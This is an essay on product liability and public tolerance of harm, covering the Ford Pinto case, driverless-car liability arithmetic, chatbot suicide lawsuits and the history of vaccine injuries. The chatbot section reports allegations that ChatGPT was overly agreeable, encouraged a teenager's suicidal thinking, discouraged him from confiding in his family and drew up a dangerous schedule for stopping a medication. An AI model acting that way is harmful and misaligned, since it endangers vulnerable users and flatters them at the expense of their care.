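The most famous case about a safety trade-off is Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, was hit from behind and caught fire. The fire killed the driver, Lily Gray, and badly burned her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. Trial evidence showed that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and that improvements costing $15.30 per car would have protected it in rear-end collisions at up to 34 to 38 mph. In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and a state appeals court upheld that amount in 1981.

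Many people remember the Ford Pinto case for a Ford memo that compared the $137 million cost of a safety improvement with $49.5 million in deaths, injuries and burned vehicles. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (Schwartz, 1991) showed that the popular story is mostly wrong. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, covered American cars in general and used a value of about $200,000 per life from federal regulators. The jury never saw it. Schwartz also found that the Pinto's overall death rate was about average for small cars of its time, though it did worse in rear-end fires. The average overall record did not protect Ford from liability for a specific fault it could have fixed cheaply.

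Experiments suggest that jurors dislike companies that put a price on lives. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, the economist Kip Viscusi (2000) gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults a case about a car fault that caused fatal fires. Some read that the company had compared the cost of a repair with the value of the lives it would save, and they tended to punish the company more severely. Participants also set higher awards when the company had put a higher value on each life, possibly because they used that figure as a starting point.

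This is a bad incentive, because a company that carefully weighs safety improvements can end up worse off than one that doesn't consider them. But Viscusi's participants read short summaries and did not discuss the case with other jurors. He also contributed to a wider body of research on punitive damages that Exxon partly funded. In 2008 the Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because of the funding. The Pinto case suggests another limit, since the judge cut the punitive damages by 97%.

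Experiments have found that makers of automated cars may face claims even for crashes that someone else caused. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 2,677 people. When an automated car was in a crash that wasn't its fault, participants paid more attention to it than to a human-driven car in the same position and thought more about what it could have done differently, so they held its maker more liable. The participants judged as consumers, not as jurors instructed by a judge, but lawyers may consider such reactions when valuing a settlement.

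A doctor who disagrees with an AI can face greater liability when the AI is right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
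|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its warnings are false alarms | 49% |

The AI's agreement gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but its disagreement greatly increased liability. A radiologist worried about lawsuits might therefore follow the AI's warnings even when they are probably wrong, leading to unnecessary scans and treatment. The last row suggests that statistics can help in court. One figure about the AI's errors removed the whole increase in liability, although the effect was smaller in the lung-cancer case. The figure helped because it bore directly on whether the radiologist had acted reasonably. A company's total of lives saved bears less directly on a particular crash.

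### What each mile costs in payouts

A safer driver can pay more for the harm it causes if each death costs it more. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose human drivers cause 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, and their insurers pay $0.5 million for each. Many payments are low because insurance policies have limits and most drivers have few assets. A machine causes only 0.25 deaths over the same distance, but its maker is a large company and pays an average of $10 million. The costs are:

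Human drivers: 1.25 × $0.5 million = $625,000 per 100 million miles, or 0.625 cents a mile.

Machine: 0.25 × $10 million = $2.5 million per 100 million miles, or 2.5 cents a mile.

The machine is five times as safe as human drivers, but its total payouts are four times as large. In general, its cost relative to human drivers is the ratio of the payouts per case, here 20, divided by the safety multiple, here 5.

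| Safety multiple | Machine's payouts per mile | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 cents | 20 times as much |
| 5 | 2.5 cents | 4 times as much |
| 10 | 1.25 cents | Twice as much |
| 20 | 0.625 cents | The same |
| 40 | 0.31 cents | Half as much |

The costs are equal only at a multiple of 20. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they reach that multiple for deaths.

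A few verdicts can greatly change the average payout. If 49 of 50 deaths lead to settlements of $5 million each and the fiftieth leads to a judgment of $243 million, the average is about $9.8 million. Without the $200 million in punitive damages included in that judgment, the average would be about $5.8 million, and the cost per mile would fall from about 2.4 cents to 1.4 cents. This is one reason business groups care so much about limits on punitive damages.

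Courts don't compensate the maker for the deaths its machine prevents. In this example, the machine prevents one death per 100 million miles. At about $13 million per life, roughly the value the US Department of Transportation uses, that benefit is worth 13 cents a mile to the public, more than five times what the maker pays out. The maker can recover some of this from passengers who will pay more for a safer ride, but it can't charge the pedestrians whose deaths the machine prevents.

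The lack of a reward would matter much less if human drivers paid as much for the deaths they cause. At $10 million per death, human driving would cost 12.5 cents a mile, and the machine would have a large advantage without special treatment from the courts. Most of the distortion therefore comes from how little human drivers pay. Requiring them to carry more insurance would reduce the distortion without taking anything away from people injured by machines.

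The amounts are also small compared with a taxi fare. Over a ten-mile ride, the machine's payouts come to 25 cents and the human driver's to about 6 cents. The 19-cent difference wouldn't ruin a company that doesn't have to pay a driver. It could matter more to a carmaker deciding whether to add an optional safety feature, especially if one verdict could exceed all the profit from it. Liability also gives the maker a reason to keep improving, since halving the machine's death rate again would save 1.25 cents a mile.

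### Does liability discourage useful innovation?

The Chamber calls large verdicts an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance, even though such systems could save thousands of lives. The opposing view is that companies design safer products when they have to pay for injuries, and that people are more willing to use a new product if they know they can sue. Studies of other industries give some support to both sides.

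Galasso and Luo (2022) provide some of the best evidence for a chilling effect in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*. Around 1990, patients sued over faulty jaw implants, and some plaintiffs also sued the companies that had supplied the raw materials. Suppliers became reluctant to sell materials for any kind of permanent implant, since those sales were a tiny part of their business and the possible losses were huge. Patents for implants then fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices. (Several vaccine makers also left the American market in the 1980s, citing lawsuits.)

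Liability could even increase deaths. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, compared American states that changed their injury laws at different times between 1981 and 2000. They linked the changes to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths overall, and suggested that lower liability had made safety products and medical care cheaper. But some reforms seemed to increase deaths, and states that limit lawsuits may differ from others in ways that also affect accidents.

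Moderate liability, however, seems to encourage research. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* that American manufacturers in industries with higher liability costs generally spent more on developing products, though the relationship reversed when those costs were very high. Galasso and Luo (2017) reported in *Tort Reform and Innovation* that patents for medical devices fell by roughly 15% in states that limited damages in malpractice cases. They think doctors who worry about lawsuits create demand for devices that make treatment safer. If that applies to AI, trucking companies and hospitals that pay for their own accidents will be more eager to buy safer machines.

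Fear of lawsuits can also make services safer. Zabinski and Black (2022) found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* that preventable injuries to hospital patients became more common in five states after those states limited malpractice damages in the early 2000s. But users can become less careful when makers have to pay for the harm. Helland and Tabarrok (2012) tested this in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, using a 1994 law that protected makers of small aircraft from most claims once a plane was 18 years old. Planes had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Drivers like McGee might respond the same way, but passengers in a driverless taxi have no control over how it drives.

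The evidence favors moderate, predictable liability over unlimited awards or broad immunity. The risk that liability will discourage useful products is probably greatest for small companies and for suppliers who earn little from each sale. The Benavides judgment against Tesla equals roughly a quarter of one percent of the company's 2025 revenue of about $95 billion, and Tesla kept expanding its robotaxi service after the verdict.

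It is harder to tell whether lawsuits have made Autopilot safer. In December 2023, more than a year and a half before the Benavides verdict, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The recall followed a long NHTSA investigation, but Tesla was also facing many lawsuits over the same weakness.

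## What happens where the benefit is hard to count, as with chatbots?

A driverless car company can answer a lawsuit or an angry regulator with a crash rate. Chatbot companies have no comparable figure for suicide and self-harm, because nobody has measured how many people their products help or hurt in a crisis. Families have brought dozens of lawsuits since 2024, but by early December 2026 no court appears to have decided whether a chatbot was to blame for a user's suicide. Companies and lawmakers have acted without waiting for an answer, mostly to protect children.

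A self-driving car can be compared with a person driving on the same roads, but it is much harder to say what a chatbot replaces. Without one, a person in despair might call a crisis line, wake a friend, search the web or talk to nobody. Each alternative gives a different baseline, and the rate of harm is not known for any of them. A chatbot could easily be worse than a good therapist and better than talking to nobody, so even in principle there is no single figure for how many times safer it is.

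### The family lawsuits

Character.AI is an app on which users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide at 14, and she blamed his long and intimate conversations with the app's characters.

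The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 she let most of it proceed. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. She also ruled that the app could count as a product where Garcia's complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not decide why Sewell died. In January 2026, court filings showed that the companies had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are confidential, and no appeals court has reviewed Conway's reasoning.

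Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

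Both accounts could be accurate, which makes causation hard to prove. Investigators can reconstruct a car crash from speeds and distances. A chat log is a far more detailed record than most crashes leave, but it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, or with a better one. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can mean that nobody else's carelessness legally counts as a cause, though there are exceptions.

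The claims have since become more varied. In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. His family says that he had no history of mental illness and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT led him to see life as suffering. Two adults who sued at the same time say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case that does not involve suicide, in which a couple allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Causation may be easier to establish in that case, since doctors know what stopping such a drug can do.

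One San Francisco court is handling many of the California cases together, so that a single judge can deal with their shared questions before any trial. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families who did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the eight allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties,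 damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. OpenAI says it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack.

The main charge is deception. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state suing under its consumer protection law generally has to show that a company misled the public. It does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It could win without anyone knowing whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides. The same approach won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023.

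### What changed after the deaths

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. That month, about five weeks after the Raines sued it, OpenAI introduced parental controls. Later that year, Character.AI went further and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company called these "extraordinary steps", Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In August 2026, OpenAI added ChatGPT for Teens, which has tighter limits.

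In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, every three hours, to take a break. From July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This will be the first official count of anything like a benefit, but a referral doesn't show that a life was saved. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill to keep children away from many companion chatbots, because he thought it could amount to a total ban for minors.

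Known victims seem to have mattered more with chatbots than with driverless cars, where the crashes with the most sympathetic victims led to no suspension. Bereaved parents gave the evidence, and the changes mostly concern people like their children. But the timing doesn't prove that the parents caused the changes. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general had also written to chatbot companies about child safety, and OpenAI had data on its users that the public had not yet seen.

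### Did the lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company first cited its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

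The accounts suggest that costs did most of the damage. Bot Mutiny relays figures from 404 Media's report on a declaration by Adams:

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

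Even in 2026, after deep cuts, Character.AI spent about $9.5 million a month on computing and pay. If it had matched its best month ever and had no legal costs, it would still have lost $4.2 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable without them. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and told the court that high development costs had caused its failure.

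The lawsuits may have hurt the company beyond the legal bills. Many AI companies lose money and depend on investors to survive. Suits over dead children could well have frightened investors off, and shutting teenagers out of the main product probably cost some revenue. None of these reports estimates either effect or gives the size of the settlements. Most likely, the company was already failing and the lawsuits hastened its collapse.

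Character.ai's chatbot may outlast the company. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named a buyer that had bid over $32 million and planned to keep the service running. A court still had to approve the sale at a hearing due on December 7 and 8. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia had opposed the sale of users' data, and the deal excludes the accounts of users under 18.

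### What is known about the benefits

OpenAI published its best-known estimate of the scale of the problem in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people:

800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million.

The figure counts people who disclosed such thoughts, not people whom ChatGPT harmed or helped. It also depends on software that detects rare conversations, so a small error rate could change it a lot. OpenAI also reported that its newest model followed the company's guidelines in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. These percentages measure what the model wrote, and the effect on people could be different.

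Better evidence comes from chatbots that researchers built as treatments. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College (2025) randomly assigned 106 adults to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks and 104 others to a waiting list. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression, average depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The effect was about 0.85 standard deviations, so the typical Therabot user improved more than about 80% of the people on the waiting list did.

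An effect that large would be impressive for a human therapist, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) compared Woebot, an older chatbot with scripted replies, with an electronic book about depression and found an effect of 0.44 among 70 students after two weeks. Li and colleagues (2023) pooled 15 randomized trials of various chatbots and found an average effect on depression of 0.64, with a wide confidence interval of 0.17 to 1.12, and no clear effect on general well-being.

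None of this carries over easily to ChatGPT or Character.AI. Dartmouth's staff monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in, and they excluded people who were actively suicidal. The trials were also far too small to detect any change in suicides. In the closest experiment on ordinary use, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and those who used it most were lonelier and socialized less (Fang et al., 2025). But participants chose how long to use it, so the result may only show that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

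Users are mostly positive about chatbots. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 and found that 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of these, 93% called the advice helpful. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

Chatbots can have identified beneficiaries as well as identified victims. Unlike the people spared by a safer car, someone who talked to a chatbot on a terrible night may be sure that it saved them, and can tell a legislator so. Such testimony is weak evidence of chatbots' overall effect, because the 30 respondents can't know what would have happened otherwise, and anyone who died after using the app could not answer the survey.

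### Why a death count settles nothing

Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical and it had no effect on their suicide risk, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year. Many would have used it in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. Lawyers could find thousands of distressing chat logs even if the product were harmless.

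The same count could be consistent with a large benefit or a large harm. Suppose ChatGPT prevented 5,000 of these deaths and caused 2,000 others. The total would be 69,000, and 2,000 families would have a just complaint against a product that had saved a net 3,000 lives. If it had instead prevented 2,000 deaths and caused 5,000, the total would be 75,000. Nobody could tell from the total which had happened, because nobody knows exactly how many of these users would have died without ChatGPT.

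Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve the problem either, because people confide in chatbots when they are already in distress. Suppose 60 in 100,000 people who confide in a chatbot die by suicide each year, compared with 8 in 100,000 of everyone else. That gap would make the chatbot look lethal whether or not it was. If 70 in 100,000 of its users would have died without it, it is saving lives. If the figure is 50, it is causing deaths.

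Random assignment would deal with this, but suicide is too rare for a trial that counts deaths to be practical. At the American rate of about 14 deaths per 100,000 a year, researchers would need about 21 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change. A more realistic trial would recruit adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts and count hospital treatment for self-harm. If 5% of them would normally need it within a year, about 14,000 participants would be enough to detect a fall to 4%. Everyone would get crisis contacts and human follow-up. Researchers could randomly assign some people to an ordinary chatbot, some to a version that ends long conversations about suicide and connects the user to a counselor, and some to the human support alone. Independent researchers would check hospital and death records and publish their plan in advance.

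Comparing the two chatbots would help a jury decide whether a safer design was available. Comparing either one with human support alone would show whether the chatbot helped, though participants assigned to human support could still open another chatbot on their phones. Few ethics boards would let teenagers into such a trial, but Character.AI's age limit offers a rough substitute. Researchers could check whether self-harm changed among 17-year-olds but not 18-year-olds after the company shut minors out. Any measured effect would probably be small, because most teenagers didn't use the app and those who did could lie about their age or switch to a competitor.

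### Does a measured benefit protect a product?

Waymo lost access to freeways despite its measured benefit, while ChatGPT has no measured effect on suicide and remains on sale throughout the United States. Part of the reason is that California could restrict Waymo through its permit, whereas a general chatbot needs no permit, so its opponents have to go through courts and legislatures. ChatGPT's popularity also protects it, so it has not yet had to rely on a safety record. It is useful for so many other things that a ban over a small share of its conversations would anger hundreds of millions of people.

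Evidence of benefit seems to matter more when officials decide how far a restriction should go. California left Waymo on city streets, where its record is strong, and removed it from freeways, where its published comparison with human drivers doesn't apply. The tightest limits on chatbots have applied to companion apps for children, and those apps' makers had little evidence that they left children better off.

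Charbel Habib, Mathias's father, made a similar distinction when his family sued. He accepted that AI would help to cure cancer and make people more productive, but said, "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old." To answer him, a company would need evidence about fifteen-year-olds who use chatbots.

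## How much harm from vaccines and drugs has the public accepted?

The public has accepted much more harm from some vaccines than from others, and the ratio of benefit to harm explains only part of the difference. American parents kept vaccinating their children against polio in 1955 after faulty batches of the vaccine had paralyzed more than 100 people, but a Lyme disease vaccine left the market in 2002 even though government advisers had found no evidence that it caused the injury people feared.

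Vaccines have the longest record among products that injure a few identifiable people while saving many who can't be identified. Researchers have also measured their benefits far better than those of chatbots. Omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, makes people less willing to accept vaccines, and it may do the same for new driverless cars.

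### The Cutter incident

The US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on April 12, 1955. Manufacturers were supposed to kill the virus with formaldehyde, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories in California still contained live virus. *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955) linked 204 cases of polio to Cutter's vaccine, 11 of them fatal. About three-quarters of the cases involved paralysis. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine themselves, and the rest were relatives or other contacts of vaccinated children.

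About 401,000 children received Cutter's vaccine, Time magazine reported that year, so it led to 51 cases for every 100,000 of them. The program as a whole did much better. Doctors and nurses had given over 4 million injections by May 7, when the Surgeon General suspended vaccination. In New York State, 4.0 in every 100,000 vaccinated children developed paralytic polio that year, compared with 20.9 in every 100,000 unvaccinated children. If that difference was typical, 4 million injections prevented

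4,000,000 × (20.9 − 4.0) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 680

cases of paralysis, while Cutter's vaccine caused about 150. The ratio is a little over 4 to 1. It is a rough estimate, because nobody had assigned the New York children at random and some states had more polio than others.

Most parents stayed calm about the polio vaccine that summer. The National Opinion Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Polio Vaccine* (1956) analyzed 2,311 interviews from the period. About 17% of parents expressed doubts or fears about the vaccine, and only 8% seemed to distrust it fundamentally. Among parents of children aged six to nine, 59% of those interviewed before mid-July had vaccinated a child or expected to that year, compared with 72% of those interviewed later. The later interviews included more people from big cities, which may account for some of the rise.

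Officials had traced the problem to particular batches and tightened the safety tests within weeks. The public may also have thought that only one company had failed. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, write that vaccine from a second company, Wyeth, caused 37 cases and that the report on them stayed confidential. The cases can't have been entirely secret, since Langmuir and colleagues discussed suspicious Wyeth cases in a paper for a public health meeting that November.

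Massachusetts did not restart its polio vaccination program in the summer of 1955. According to an essay on the history website What It Means to Be American, 4,000 people there caught polio and 1,700 were paralyzed. The vaccine would have prevented only some of these cases, because that year's supplies went mainly to seven- and eight-year-olds.

### Oral polio vaccine

In the 1960s many countries switched to an oral polio vaccine made from live, weakened virus. It was cheap and easy to give, but in rare cases the virus regained its strength and paralyzed a child or somebody close to them. *Vaccine chronicle in Japan* describes a 1960 outbreak with about 5,800 cases of paralysis, after which the Japanese government imported the oral vaccine and gave out 15 million doses within a month.

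The same article puts the risk at one case of paralysis per 1.4 million recipients. *Immunogenicity study to investigate the interchangeability among three different types* gives a higher estimate of about 4 per million births. At those rates, vaccinating 15 million children would paralyze between 11 and 60 people. If vaccination prevented just one more outbreak like the one in 1960, the ratio of benefit to harm would be between 100 and 540 to 1.

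Once the vaccine had eliminated wild polio in the United States, most of its benefit was no longer visible. The country had its last locally acquired case of wild polio in 1979, according to *Vaccine policy changes and epidemiology of poliomyelitis in the United States* (2004), but the vaccine continued to paralyze about nine Americans a year. The CDC linked 125 of the 133 cases of paralytic polio between 1980 and 1994 to the vaccine. The vaccine scientist Stanley Plotkin recalls in *Stanley Plotkin, MD, Discusses Scientific Progress and the Complexities of Public Health* that these cases "became unacceptable" once wild polio was gone.

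For decades, the United States and Japan accepted a known, avoidable injury to a few children from the oral polio vaccine, even though a killed vaccine had existed since 1955. The United States began to return to a killed vaccine in 1997 and completed the change in 2000. Japan had no wild polio after 1980 but kept the oral vaccine until 2012, which still offered protection against imported polio in those years.

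### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) recount that the manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government covered them against injury claims. Sencer and Millar believe this demand convinced people that something was wrong with the vaccine.

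The program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause temporary or lasting paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counted 1,098 patients over four months, of whom 532 had recently received the vaccine. Some of those 532 would have developed the syndrome without it. CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* puts the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 extra cases.

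Officials stopped the program on December 16. The epidemic never came, so the vaccine had injured hundreds of people without protecting anyone. Newspapers called the program a fiasco, and a new health secretary dismissed Sencer, the CDC's director, who therefore had a reputation to defend when he gave his account.

The decision to vaccinate looked better in March than in December. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 100 in every 100,000 people, and a perfect vaccine would have saved them all. Even with only a 1% chance of a pandemic, vaccination would have saved an average of one life per 100,000 people. That would have justified one case of Guillain-Barré per 100,000, since most patients survive it. One government adviser had wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. That would have avoided the injuries, but officials feared the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate people.

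### Whooping cough vaccine and the lawsuits

The old whole-cell vaccine against pertussis, or whooping cough, contained entire killed bacteria and often caused fever and soreness. According to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, about 0.06% of vaccinated children had a seizure brought on by fever, and a similar share had a brief shock-like episode that did no lasting harm. Many parents feared that the vaccine also caused permanent brain damage. Discover's *Why Americans Fear They’re Playing Vaccine Roulette* describes an April 1982 television documentary that showed severely disabled children and blamed the vaccine.

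Parents sued, and *Pertussis Prevention* reports that the lawsuits forced many manufacturers to stop making the pertussis vaccine. In 1984 two of the three commercial suppliers in the United States stopped selling it, and the resulting shortage led the CDC to recommend postponing some doses. Congress responded with a compensation law in 1986.

Lawsuits could threaten a useful vaccine because it was cheap and earned little profit per dose. If a company made a profit of 10 cents on each dose, a $1 million award for a disabled child's lifelong care would equal the profit from ten million doses.

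In the 1980s, it was hard to tell whether the vaccine had caused the brain damage. *Prevention of Pertussis, Tetanus, and Diphtheria with Vaccines in the United States* reports that the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, later accepted a link with acute brain illness. But researchers have since found that some of these children had Dravet syndrome, a severe genetic epilepsy. Fever from the vaccine probably brought on their first seizures without causing the underlying disease. In a Dutch study, *Prevalence of SCN1A-Related Dravet Syndrome among Children Reported with Seizures following Vaccination*, two of the children with Dravet syndrome also had seizures after vaccines with no pertussis component.

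Japan suspended its whooping cough vaccine in 1975 after two infants died, and many parents refused it even after it returned. In 1979 the country had about 13,000 cases of whooping cough and 41 deaths, which gives some idea of the harm that stopping a vaccine can do. Most rich countries eventually adopted a purified vaccine that causes fewer reactions.

### RotaShield

In August 1998, the United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine that protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea. By July 1999, doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October, when there were 101 confirmed cases. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* gives the risk as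 about 1 in 10,000 recipients.

Rotavirus killed 20 to 60 American children a year. The vaccine prevented about 80% of severe illness, so giving it to all of the roughly 4 million babies born each year might have saved 16 to 48 lives and caused 400 bowel blockages. American hospitals can treat nearly all of these blockages. Still, it is easy to see why parents would refuse a vaccine that caused 8 to 25 emergencies for each life it saved.

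The figures were very different in poor countries. Rotavirus killed between 352,000 and 592,000 children a year worldwide. Vaccines of this kind work less well in poor countries, but if all 130 million babies born each year had received RotaShield and it had prevented only half of these deaths, it would have saved 176,000 to 296,000 lives a year and caused 13,000 blockages. Even if every blockage had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved at least 13 children for each one it killed.

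*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* argues that the failure to test RotaShield further and use it in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths. That estimate is probably too high. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended two successor vaccines for every country in 2009, but only 81 countries had introduced them by May 2016, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. If RotaShield had reached an average of 15% of the world's infants over ten years, it would have saved roughly 260,000 to 440,000 lives. Even that many deaths would be a terrible result of the withdrawal. But a health minister who wanted to use RotaShield would have had to explain why local children should get a vaccine that Americans considered too dangerous for their own children.

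### LYMErix and Dengvaxia

LYMErix, the Lyme disease vaccine, went on sale in 1998. *What Stage Are We at in the Development of Vaccines* reports an efficacy of 76% after three doses and 49% after two. Scientists had noticed that a protein in the vaccine resembled a human one, and suggested that it might trigger arthritis in people with certain genes. *Lessons Unlearned* notes that this hypothesis was based on eleven patients. In January 2001, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration reviewed the safety reports and found no causal link.

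The manufacturer withdrew LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine, in 2002 because of poor sales. *Expanding the role of bacterial vaccines into life-course vaccination strategies* attributes the low sales partly to bad publicity, but also to weak official recommendations and low awareness of the disease. The vaccine was inconvenient, and doctors can usually treat Lyme disease with antibiotics, so it might have failed even without the bad publicity.

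The dengue vaccine Dengvaxia posed a real danger to some children. The Philippines began giving it to schoolchildren in April 2016. In November 2017, after more than 830,000 children had received it, its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in children who had never had the disease. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* cites estimates that 80% to 85% of children in the program had already had dengue, so about 125,000 to 166,000 had not.

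The vaccine could help between 4 and 5.7 children for every one it could harm. The program could therefore have prevented more severe illness than it caused even if, on average, it helped each child in the larger group only a quarter as much as it harmed each child in the smaller one. But nobody had given these children the blood test that can show who has had dengue before. On Frick's view of risk, the children who had never had dengue would have a strong complaint, because officials could have found out that the vaccine's risks outweighed its benefits for them.

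The vaccine was only partly effective even for the children it suited, so some of them still caught dengue. Much of the public blamed the vaccine for every case, and doctors could not easily tell which cases it had caused. The government suspended the program. In surveys, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are safe fell from 82% in 2015 to 21% in 2018. Vaccination rates for other diseases also dropped, and *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* links the drop to outbreaks of measles and polio.

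### AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine

Several European countries stopped using AstraZeneca's vaccine in mid-March 2021 after reports of unusual blood clots. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* cites a poll taken that week in which people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were more likely to consider the vaccine unsafe than safe. By June 2022, Britain had recorded 443 cases of clotting with low platelets after about 49 million doses, according to *Cerebral venous sinus thrombosis following ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine*. That is about 0.9 cases per 100,000 doses, or 1.8 per 100,000 two-dose courses.

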